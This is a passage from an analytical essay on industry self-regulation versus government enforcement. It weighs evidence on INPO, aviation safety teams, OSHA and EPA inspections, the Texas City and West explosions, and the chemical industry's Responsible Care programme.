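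Because every American utility joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members, and much else changed over the same years. The NRC revised its own oversight after Three Mile Island. A research institute funded by the utilities developed standard safety guidelines and better ways of detecting worn parts. Taylor and Wolak add that the number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25, which put more plants under experienced managers. Some states began to reward high output. In California, for example, a 1988 agreement fixed the price of power from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. Many plants later began selling into wholesale markets, which gave them a similar incentive.

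The capacity factor had also started to rise before INPO existed. It was below 50 per cent in the early 1970s, when many reactors were new and their operators were still learning. Even Devanney, who thinks INPO far more effective than the NRC, attributes much of the 1980s rise to growing demand for electricity in a country with too many power stations. French utilities, which had standard designs and many plants under one owner, reached high efficiency earlier than American ones, so a good record did not require an organisation like INPO.

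A 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell gives INPO somewhat better support. They estimated each plant's risk of an unplanned outage from the length of its uninterrupted runs. The risk had been falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants that had been worst before. INPO's pressure on poor performers would produce that pattern, but so would closer attention from the NRC. Some of the worst plants would also have improved anyway if they had just had bad luck before 1979. INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit because it worked closely with the weakest plants, but nobody has separated its share from the regulator's.

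### Voluntary safety measures in aviation

Airlines also share a reputation. According to the oil spill commission, only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, and the industry could not grow until it persuaded more of them to fly. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, regard industry consortia as key to better safety in both aviation and nuclear power.

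The best-known aviation example is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which airlines, manufacturers, labour unions and the FAA formed in the late 1990s after several fatal crashes. Unlike INPO, it includes the regulator as a member. Its analysts identify the events that led to each past accident, then propose measures that might have interrupted them, such as new cockpit equipment or a change in pilot training. They estimate how likely each measure would have been to prevent each accident and how practical it would be. The team then adopts the measures it expects to reduce risk the most for the effort required, and its members agree to carry them out without waiting for a regulation.

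The team aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years. According to the FAA, the risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Risk here means the share of people on board who died in each accident, added up across all accidents and divided by the number of flights. For example, if one crash kills everyone aboard, another kills half, and airlines make ten million flights in the period, the risk is 1.5 per ten million.

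The 83 per cent figure compares the whole industry with its past, so it reflects everything that changed. The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. Some of the team's measures also became law. The FAA made it compulsory to fit equipment that warns pilots of high ground ahead, which was among the first measures the team adopted. Because fatal crashes are rare, a rate measured from a bad period also tends to fall afterwards. The analysts' estimates for each measure avoid some of these problems, but they require the analysts to judge how well a remedy would have worked in an accident whose cause they already knew.

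### Secrecy

INPO does not publish its evaluations or grades. It once sent every report to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these early reports, which he obtained through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility subject to freedom-of-information law. He found the language so tactful that the inspectors seemed to be softening their criticism, because chief executives worried about who might read it. INPO then restricted each report to the utility concerned, and Ellis testified that discussions became more candid. In 1993 INPO won a nine-year legal dispute with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader over access to its material. Confidential incident reporting in aviation similarly depends on offering confidentiality in return for candour.

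Critics reply that outsiders cannot tell whether INPO is doing its job. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused it of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and prominent critic of the industry, argued that because INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, a declining plant should fall below INPO's first and, if INPO's enforcement worked, recover before it broke a federal rule. Yet Davis-Besse and the Cook plant in Michigan both had outages of more than a year, and Palo Verde in Arizona was still recovering from a decline when he wrote. At Davis-Besse in 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the NRC had failed to prevent.

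Lochbaum, like the cargo door investigators, picked cases where something had gone wrong, so his list proves that INPO can miss a serious decline but doesn't show how often it does. INPO could answer him by publishing how many plants it had graded poorly and how many of those had recovered before breaking a rule, but secrecy prevents that.

Publishing the grades without the reports would be a compromise. In 1985 the Sillin panel of industry leaders recommended that INPO name the excellent plants and those needing special attention, the only one of the panel's recommendations that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, also called for publicly naming chronically poor performers. Stoneturn Consultants point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already sees INPO's assessments, and ask why the public should not. They would leave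 publication to the utilities, one of which had recently disclosed a low rating. A list of grades need not expose what a technician told an inspector in confidence. But executives would have more reason to fight a poor grade if their shareholders could see it, and INPO's early experience suggests that its graders might then become more lenient.

### Deference

A regulator that trusts the industry's own inspectors may stop checking for itself. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) argued in 1996 that this had happened at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). POGO counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made, and another 389 that operators said they had made but the NRC had not verified. It also quoted an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In a 1993 report by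 the agency's inspector general, some inspectors said their superiors discouraged them from finding violations.

Some of POGO's evidence is weaker than it looks. The group objected that the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. But the NRC also closes an issue when it has studied it and decided that no new requirement is warranted, which may sometimes be right. The failures to make or verify improvements are harder to excuse, because the NRC had already decided that plants should make them.

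Defenders reply that INPO supplements government inspection rather than replacing it. NRC staff inspect the same plants and meet with INPO four times a year, and INPO tells them when it finds serious problems. The two organizations remain close, and INPO wrote a section of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, the NRC's May 2026 account of American nuclear safety for other governments. The Union of Concerned Scientists sees the risk in letting one kind of check replace the other. It strongly opposed a proposal to replace some NRC engineering inspections with plants' self-assessments, because the inspections look for hidden faults that other checks may miss.

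### When its defenders expect it to work

Ellis, who ran INPO for years, does not recommend copying it everywhere. In a 2015 talk, he asked why self-regulation worked in nuclear power and "why can't it be replicated", and he called it "not perfect and not sufficient" even there. The utilities had been through a crisis that threatened all of them. Bill Lee of Duke Power was a forceful leader, and the utilities gave one another an ultimatum to join. They used nearly identical technology, had few trade secrets and mostly served separate regions, so a utility lost little by showing its plant to another's engineers. INPO also chose a chief executive from outside the industry and focused only on nuclear safety.

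Taylor and Wolak emphasise that customers can get electricity from sources other than nuclear power. Governments can therefore close every reactor after one accident, as several European countries decided to do after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Banks have less to fear from one another's failures, because no government can do without banking. Responsible Care relies on similar peer pressure in the chemical industry, which is also hard to do without.

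Oil companies meet fewer of these conditions. The oil spill commission noted that they drill in many kinds of places with changing technology, compete with one another and guard their methods. They might also face antitrust suits if they agreed on common rules. The commission still recommended a safety institute for them, partly because the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before 1979. A crisis and a well-run institute may therefore unite a fragmented industry.

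The conditions that favor self-regulation can also deteriorate. When regulators set the price of electricity, a utility gained little by running a reactor that should have been shut down. Taylor and Wolak warn that in a wholesale market the price can reach $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while running costs are about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $3 million an hour above its running costs, and its managers would lose that money by shutting it down to investigate a fault.

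Most of these defenders also want a strong regulator behind the industry body. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that William Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, told Reuters he wanted an INPO for oil "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". His commission gave two examples of what can happen without a strong regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Electric utilities persuaded the government to let them manage coal ash under their own voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of it. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants, which INPO and the NRC oversee.

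INPO's success may now weaken that support. In the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), a public discussion held in March, the agency's head of operations said it was considering "pretty ambitious updates" to its oversight because plants had performed well for so long. Its chairman, who had worked for an international body closely linked to INPO, said the record of the plants and INPO gave him confidence in the changes. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, had already asked for more in *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), which proposed "streamlining" the NRC's offices for research, investigations and internal oversight. If the agency cuts back too far, INPO may have less help the next time a utility ignores it.

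## The case that inspection and penalties matter more than legal status

People who think enforcement drives compliance argue that a law is close to a voluntary standard if nobody checks compliance, because a firm that ignores it loses nothing. A voluntary standard can work well if a regulator is watching and has the power to act. This view fits the case of Philadelphia Electric, which put up with INPO's private criticism for years and replaced its managers only after the NRC had shut its Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

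On this view, making a standard compulsory changes little unless inspectors enforce it, and sending inspectors to enforce an existing law can change a good deal. Legal status still matters, because a regulator can usually fine a firm only for breaching a binding rule.

### How large a fine has to be

In the ten-firm example, a firm loses $2 million a year by taking the precaution. If a law requires the precaution, a firm that cares only about money will comply when the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds $2 million.

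| Chance of detection in a year | The fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4 million |
| 10% | $20 million |
| 1% | $200 million |

The chance of detection depends on how often inspectors come and on what they notice. If they visit one year in five and spot the missing precaution half the time, the chance in any year is 10 per cent. If they only read the maintenance log on those visits, they might spot it one time in twenty, which lowers the chance to 1 per cent. The fine then has to be ten times as large to deter as much.

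A government can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily only up to a point, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. A company worth $50 million that faces a 1 per cent chance of detection each year has an expected loss of at most $500,000 a year, however large the fine, so it will skip a precaution that costs $2 million a year. Only a detection rate above 4 per cent would make the precaution worthwhile. As with liability, firms with fewer assets are harder to deter.

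Legal limits on fines can have the same effect. In 2025 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, could fine an employer at most $165,514 for each wilful or repeated violation. It would have to prove about 121 such violations to fine an employer $20 million.

Most firms don't break most rules, as they would if they reasoned only in this way. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that American plants mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections and fines were rare. He showed that a regulator can get more compliance from small fines by keeping two lists. A firm caught in violation goes on the second list, where inspections are frequent and penalties heavier, and has to earn its way back to the first, so being caught costs it much more than the initial fine. Other explanations are that managers overestimate the risk of being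 caught, or that many of them think they should obey the law.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes how a regulator might deal with firms whose motives differ. It arranges the regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion, the most used, at the base. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, its permanent loss.

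An inspector could apply the pyramid to Calder Chlorine, the invented firm that skipped 50 of its 120 valve tests. She would first explain the danger to the plant manager and agree on a date for catching up. If the tests were still undone at her next visit, she would send a formal warning, and after that impose a fine. If Calder kept signing for tests that nobody had carried out, her agency could prosecute the company and then suspend its licence to store chlorine. If Calder started testing at any point, she would go back to persuasion.

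The inspector starts with the mildest measure because she does not know why Calder failed. Its managers may be willing but disorganised, in which case advice takes little effort and a fine would only make them defensive, or they may be calculating and ignore her until doing so costs more than the tests. She finds out which by escalating one step at a time. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator with severe sanctions in reserve can settle more cases by talking, since both sides know that refusing can lead to those sanctions.

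The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only penalty is closure will hesitate to use it over 50 valve tests, and Calder will know that. The inspector also has to return often, because if she visits once every twenty years, Calder's managers may have retired before she reaches the second step.

### Plants that promised to police themselves

If this account is right, firms should keep voluntary promises better when inspectors are close by. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested this on a sample of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, using records from 1993 to 2003. They studied self-reporting under the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Audit Policy, which cuts or waives penalties for a firm that finds its own violation, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. A plant that reports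 itself is in effect promising the regulator that it will look for its own violations. The researchers examined which plants later improved their compliance and which plants' promise was only symbolic.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. The finding about competitors fits the ten-firm example, because a plant that keeps its promise while its rivals cut corners is at a cost disadvantage, and inspecting the rivals reduces that disadvantage.

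Plants were also more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. A simple model of fines would not predict this, because in such a model a threat can only help. Short and Toffel attribute the difference to motive. A manager who volunteers may come to see self-policing as part of running a decent plant, while one who signs up to escape a penalty has no further reason to self-police once the penalty goes away. The finding fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that the threat should stay in the background while the firm is cooperating.

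Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. A regulator would most like those plants to reform, and would take the largest risk by trusting them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

The study was not an experiment, so selection effects could bias its findings, especially the one about threats. Regulators tend to threaten plants they already suspect, and those plants may have been worse at following through for reasons not in the records. The finding about surveillance is somewhat more reliable, because heavily monitored plants looked better even though inspectors also tend to visit plants where they expect trouble, which should bias the result the other way.

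### A lottery for inspections

Ordinary inspection records are a poor guide to what inspections achieve. Inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, with or without a visit, so comparing injuries before and after a visit would make inspections look more effective than they are.

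California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random, which solves both problems. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) paired 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. All belonged to single-site firms. The injury figures came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. This was sensible because an inspector who checks an employer's own injury log may prompt the employer to record more injuries, and the inspection would then seem to have made the workplace more dangerous.

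Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the control group and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The average cost per injury was therefore about 19 per cent lower. This may mean that serious injuries fell the most, though a few very expensive claims can change the total a lot.

The researchers also found no detectable effect on the firms' employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or survival. They estimated that extending such inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion, Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reported. The article also gave Michael Toffel's view that random compulsory inspections are a better investment than voluntary compliance programmes. The study does not support that view, because it compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones and did not test a voluntary programme.

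The same three researchers later studied a larger federal programme. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes how OSHA aimed these inspections at workplaces outside construction with the highest injury rates, typically two to four times the national average. OSHA had more eligible workplaces than it could inspect, so it chose among some of them at random. In a 2023 paper on the programme, the researchers estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9 per cent. Two randomised studies of different sets of workplaces therefore produced nearly the same estimate, which is unusually good evidence in this field. The effect is modest, equivalent to a workplace going from eleven injuries a year to ten.

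### Inspections with and without penalties

An inspection could reduce injuries because managers fear a fine, or because the inspector points out a hazard they had overlooked. If fear is the reason, inspections that end without a penalty should reduce injuries less.

Reviews of the research mostly find that enforcement reduces workplace injuries. A 2016 systematic review by Emile Tompa and colleagues at the Institute for Work and Health in Toronto found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. A 2013 review for Cochrane, a network that sets strict rules for weighing medical evidence, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long run but perhaps not in the short run. It found the size of the effect uncertain and rated most of the evidence as poor.

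The most detailed estimate comes from Pennsylvania factories between 1998 and 2005. Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that inspections with penalties cut injuries by 19 to 24 per cent a year over the following two years at factories with 20 to 250 workers. They found no measurable effect from inspections with penalties at smaller or larger factories, or from inspections without penalties.

However, inspectors fine the workplaces where they find serious faults, and those have the most room to improve. A factory that passes its inspection may have had nothing to fix. So part of the gap between fined and unfined workplaces probably reflects their condition when inspected. The randomised studies cannot show how large that part is, because they average over visits with and without fines.

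An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer to separating the effect of inspection from that of punishment. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2018) arranged for the state's pollution regulator to inspect a random group of factories more than twice as often as usual. Average pollution barely changed. The regulator reserved its costly penalties, such as closure, for extreme polluters, so most of the extra visits found violations that it was not going to punish. The experiment concerned pollution, and the regulator had weak intermediate sanctions, while American inspectors have more of them. Still, the result is what the threshold would suggest, since doubling the chance of detection does not raise the expected penalty if the fine is zero.

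### Chemical plants before and after Texas City

Two federal rules govern the prevention of major accidents at American chemical plants and refineries. OSHA's process safety management standard, issued in 1992, protects workers, while the EPA's risk management rule, issued in 1996, protects people living nearby. Both require a safety management system. The EPA's rule sorts processes into three programmes according to the threat they pose, and the strictest programme has nearly the same requirements as OSHA's standard. The EPA also requires each plant to submit a summary of its safety arrangements, including its accident history and a worst-case scenario.

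OSHA originally planned to enforce its standard by having specially trained teams spend weeks at a plant, checking whether its safety programme worked in practice. It made very few of these visits, and people publicly asked why after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180 on March 23, 2005. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid escaped through an old-fashioned vent stack open to the air, and the vapour caught fire.

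The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, reported in 2007 that federal OSHA had made only nine planned, thorough inspections nationwide between 1995 and 2005, none of them at a refinery. OSHA inspectors had been to Texas City several times, mostly after deaths or complaints, but they examined the particular incident rather than the plant's process safety as a whole. In 1992 OSHA cited the refinery, then owned by Amoco, over a similar open vent, but withdrew the citation in a settlement. The Board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said the company would probably have prevented the disaster if it had followed existing rules.

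Texas City therefore supports the enforcement school's argument, because a binding rule had been in force for more than a decade and few people had checked whether anyone followed it. But investigators studied Texas City, like the DC-10, because it went wrong. The condition of refineries that had not exploded would be better evidence. OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections in 2007, on the Board's recommendation, and two years later complained to the industry that its inspectors kept finding the same violations. So poor compliance was not limited to BP. However, most of the refineries with violations never had an explosion, which makes a violation a weak predictor of one.

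OSHA's treatment of BP afterwards resembles a climb up the pyramid, starting near the middle. In September 2005 BP agreed to pay $21.3 million, then the largest penalty in OSHA's history, and to correct the faults. OSHA inspected again in 2009 and proposed a further $87.4 million in penalties, mostly for corrections it said BP had not made. BP disputed this but paid $50.6 million in 2010 to settle that part of the case. The record fine had not by itself secured full compliance, and OSHA discovered the shortfall by reinspecting.

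The EPA's rule had a similar gap. The agency's inspector general reported in 2009 that, since the programme began in 1999, the EPA had not inspected or audited 296 of the 493 facilities it considered high-risk. In April 2013 a fertiliser warehouse exploded in the town of West, Texas, killing 15 people, 12 of them first responders, according to Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026). OSHA had last inspected the warehouse in 1985, when it fined it $30. One visit in 28 years is a chance of inspection of under 4 per cent a year. However, more visits under the two accident-prevention rules might not have prevented the explosion, because neither rule listed ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser that blew up.

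A legal duty can also remain in force while one route to enforcing it closes. Alongside detailed accident-prevention rules, the Clean Air Act imposes a general duty on plants to prevent accidental releases. In September 2026 the EPA confirmed that a plant's operating permit need not cover this general duty (National Law Review, *What's New in New Source Review?*, 2026). Members of the public can petition the EPA to object to a permit, so the change affects neighbours who want to raise the general duty that way. The EPA can still enforce the duty, and permits must still cover the detailed rules.

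### Borrowed inspectors

A regulator with too few inspectors can require firms to hire outside auditors. The EPA introduced third-party audits in January 2017, in a rule that followed a presidential order issued after the West explosion. It rescinded most of that rule's new accident-prevention requirements, including the audits, in 2019, restored the audits in 2024, and now proposes to remove them again. Under the 2024 rule, a plant must commission an audit after a single reportable accident. The auditor's report goes directly to the audit committee of the company's board, and the plant must explain in its next submission to the EPA why it has declined any recommendation, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026).

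*RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes two alternatives that the EPA proposed in February 2026. One would abolish the audits. The other would keep them only for plants with two or more reportable accidents in five years, and end them after ten years. The proposal would also drop the regulator's power to demand an audit and the "cooling-off" period that keeps auditors at a distance from the companies they audit. The change was still a proposal in late September, according to *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes it.

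Audits account for little of what EPA's proposal would save. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) estimates that abolishing them would save industry about $7.5 million a year, out of about $240 million in net savings from the whole proposal. Narrowing them would save about $1.9 million. Most of the savings would come from dropping a requirement that certain plants install safer technology.

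The agency says it made the proposal because some requirements duplicate OSHA's and it has no specific data showing that others reduce accidents. The second reason is weak for the audits, because plants do not have to comply with the 2024 audit provisions until May 2027, and a repeal before then would remove them before they could produce any data.

Such audits may still not work, since the plant chooses and pays the auditor. In an earlier Gujarat experiment, Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors hired by the factories they checked routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and had others re-measure some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut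 their pollution. This suggests that audits work better when the auditor does not depend on the plant for business, so removing the cooling-off period could weaken any audits that remain.

Repeated reversals may discourage compliance. According to Mondaq, every administration since Barack Obama's has amended the EPA's rule, with Democrats tightening it and Republicans loosening it. If the firm in the ten-firm example sees a 10 per cent chance of detection but thinks the rule is as likely as not to disappear before anyone enforces it, the fine must exceed $40 million, rather than $20 million, to deter it.

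### Common injuries and rare catastrophes

The best evidence for inspection concerns falls, cuts and strained backs, but the main worry in high-hazard industries is explosions. A company can reduce those injuries and still be at risk of an explosion, as BP was at Texas City. After the accident, BP set up a panel under former secretary of state James Baker, which found that the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe.

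The workplaces in the studies also differ from refineries. Each California firm had a single site, and the Pennsylvania study found no effect in factories with more than 250 workers. A large company has its own safety staff, who may already have dealt with everything an inspector could notice in a day. It may also regard the usual fine as trivial.

Deterrence should also work differently for catastrophes. BP paid far more in compensation for the explosion than in fines, so a company that understood the risk would already have had a strong reason to act. An inspector would have helped BP more by noticing the danger than by threatening penalties.

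Defenders of inspection accept much of this but answer that inspectors should look for different things. A process safety inspector checks whether alarms work, whether the plant has tested its relief valves and whether managers have acted on earlier warnings. At Texas City the alarm did not work, and managers had known about the vent for years. These are failures of implementation, and the studies of ordinary workplaces suggest that implementation improves when outsiders check it and can punish failures. Short and Toffel's results are also more relevant than injury counts because they come from industrial plants and concern compliance itself.

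This reply makes it plausible that inspection prevents catastrophes, but no study has measured the effect, and none is likely to. The industry in the earlier example has 200 plants, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe in a year. If inspections reduced that risk by 9 per cent, as they did injuries, the expected number of catastrophes in fifty years would fall from 1 to 0.91, a change too small to detect in the accident record.

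The inspections could still be worth paying for. If a catastrophe costs $10 billion, the industry's expected loss is $200 million a year, and a 9 per cent reduction saves $18 million. Inspecting every plant each year at $50,000 a visit would cost $10 million, so the visits would save more than they cost if they reduced the risk by more than 5 per cent. All these figures are invented, and whether inspections are worthwhile depends heavily on what the inspectors are competent to examine. A specialist team that stayed for weeks, as OSHA first planned, would cost much more than $50,000 and would have to reduce the risk proportionally more to break even.

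## Whether firms that join voluntary programmes become safer

Firms that join a voluntary safety programme may have fewer accidents than other firms because they were already safer when they joined, which is called a selection effect. For example, the plants about to join a programme might have 4 accidents per 100 plants in the year before it starts, while the rest of the industry has 8. Five years later, the members might have 3 and the others 6. A trade association could then truthfully advertise that its members are twice as safe. But they were twice as safe before they joined, and both groups' accident rates fell by a quarter, so the figures give no reason to think that the programme helped.

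Comparing changes instead of levels removes any constant difference between members and non-members, but the result can depend on whether one uses absolute or percentage changes. Accidents fell by 2 per 100 plants among non-members and by 1 among members, so a researcher who used absolute changes would conclude that the programme had slowed its members' improvement. Comparing changes also misleads if firms join because they are already improving. A new chief executive who cares about safety may join the programme and replace the corroded pipes in the same year, but would have replaced them without the programme.

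Selection can also make a good programme look bad. Firms with poor safety records have more to gain from the respectability of membership, and if many of them join, members can have more accidents than non-members even if the programme prevents some. All these problems arise with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which several research teams have studied using different methods.

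### What Responsible Care asked of its members

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies soon found that the public blamed all of them. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes a Dow Chemical vice president who realised that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

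The companies' trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the safe use of products. Together they listed more than 100 management practices but left firms to decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

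Each company assessed its own progress once a year in a report that its chief executive signed and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one by the time King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO put much stronger pressure on nuclear utilities.

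In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested whether members followed the codes by telephoning 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants telephoned. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

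### Members' pollution

King and Lenox studied pollution because serious accidents were too rare to be a useful measure of a firm. They used data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions, on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

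Large firms, well-known firms and firms that made mostly chemicals were more likely to join, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But firms whose plants were dirtier than similar plants were also more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2.

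One explanation is that customers and campaigners could not easily tell careful members from careless ones, so a careless firm could join, enjoy the reputation and do little. Another is that members reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. When King and Lenox compared the same firms before and after joining or leaving, members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. But few firms joined or left during the period, so this comparison could not have revealed much. King and Lenox were confident only that they had found no sign of a benefit.

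Their data had another weakness. They estimated plants' sizes in earlier years from each plant's report of its output relative to the year before. An early draft of a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, warns that a plant might enter a one-fifth fall in output as 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of that study, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It deals with selection by using reasons for joining that are unrelated to how the plant in question is run. Suppose regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for a reason that has little to do with Louisiana. Economists call such a reason an instrumental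 variable, and it works somewhat like assigning membership by lottery, provided it affects the outcome only through membership. That condition would fail here if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant.

Weighted by toxicity, members' plants polluted 15.9 per cent more on average than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference was equal to about four years of cuts. The early draft, which used fewer plants, found no difference on average, though some versions of its analysis found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later version found that members' plants became cleaner on average.

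### Members' accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms, also from 1988 to 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, which employers must report to OSHA. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, report that members averaged 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members. This comparison does not adjust for members' tendency to own larger plants in more hazardous lines of business.

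After adjusting for selection, the researchers concluded that Responsible Care prevented many accidents:

| Method and type of accident | Accidents prevented per 100 member plants a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable, all accidents | 2.99 | 69.3% |
| Instrumental variable, process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 5.75 | 85.9% |
| Matching, all accidents | 0.66 | about 29% |

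The last percentage comes from adding the 0.66 to members' actual rate of 1.59. Matching pairs each member plant with a non-member that is similar in recorded ways, such as size and past inspections. It cannot account for unrecorded differences, such as how much managers care about safety. The instrumental variable is meant to account for those.

The instrument was the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of "hazardous air pollutants", a legal category for which plants had to install the best available controls. A firm with a high share had to cut its pollution whether or not it joined Responsible Care. Following the programme's pollution code would therefore cost it little extra, and it would gain publicity by joining. If this share has no other connection with accidents, the firms that joined because of it can be used to estimate how membership affects safety.

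Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three reasons to think there is no other connection. Plants usually meet the air rules by burning or absorbing gases before they leave the site, which is different work from guarding machinery or relieving pressure. Separate agencies enforce the two sets of rules. And breathing small amounts of a toxic chemical usually causes illness years later, so it wouldn't show up as a sudden death.

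These reasons are plausible but incomplete. The share also reflects which chemicals a firm handles, and some are more likely than others to burn or explode. A firm under heavy pressure over its emissions might hire engineers who also notice a faulty valve, or it might replace a dangerous solvent. The researchers control for how polluting each plant and its sector are, which removes some of this problem, but pollution is only a rough guide to explosion risk.

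The instrument also may not predict membership in the way the argument requires. In the 2013 study, firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were significantly more likely to join. In Li and colleagues' 2014 paper, which covers 1995 to 2010, the share had no significant effect on membership. The later version of that paper, *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), reports in an appendix that firms with a high share were significantly less likely to belong. The two teams used different years and controls, so their results need not agree, but they also reasoned in opposite directions. Li and colleagues expected a firm that had already paid for compulsory equipment to be reluctant to spend more on a voluntary programme. If a high share could as easily discourage firms from joining as encourage them, it is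 an unreliable basis for an estimate.

The results are also hard to reconcile. The count of all accidents includes every process and code-related accident, so the programme cannot have prevented 5.75 of those per 100 plants while preventing only 2.99 accidents in total. The estimates come from separate models, and random error could explain the contradiction, but only if the error is large. The estimate for all accidents is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members.

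The matching estimate of 0.66 is easier to believe. It implies that the programme prevented about 50 serious accidents over the fourteen years, during which members' plants had about 126. The instrumental estimate implies that it prevented nearly 240. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents in its early years, but by much less than the headline figure of 69 per cent.

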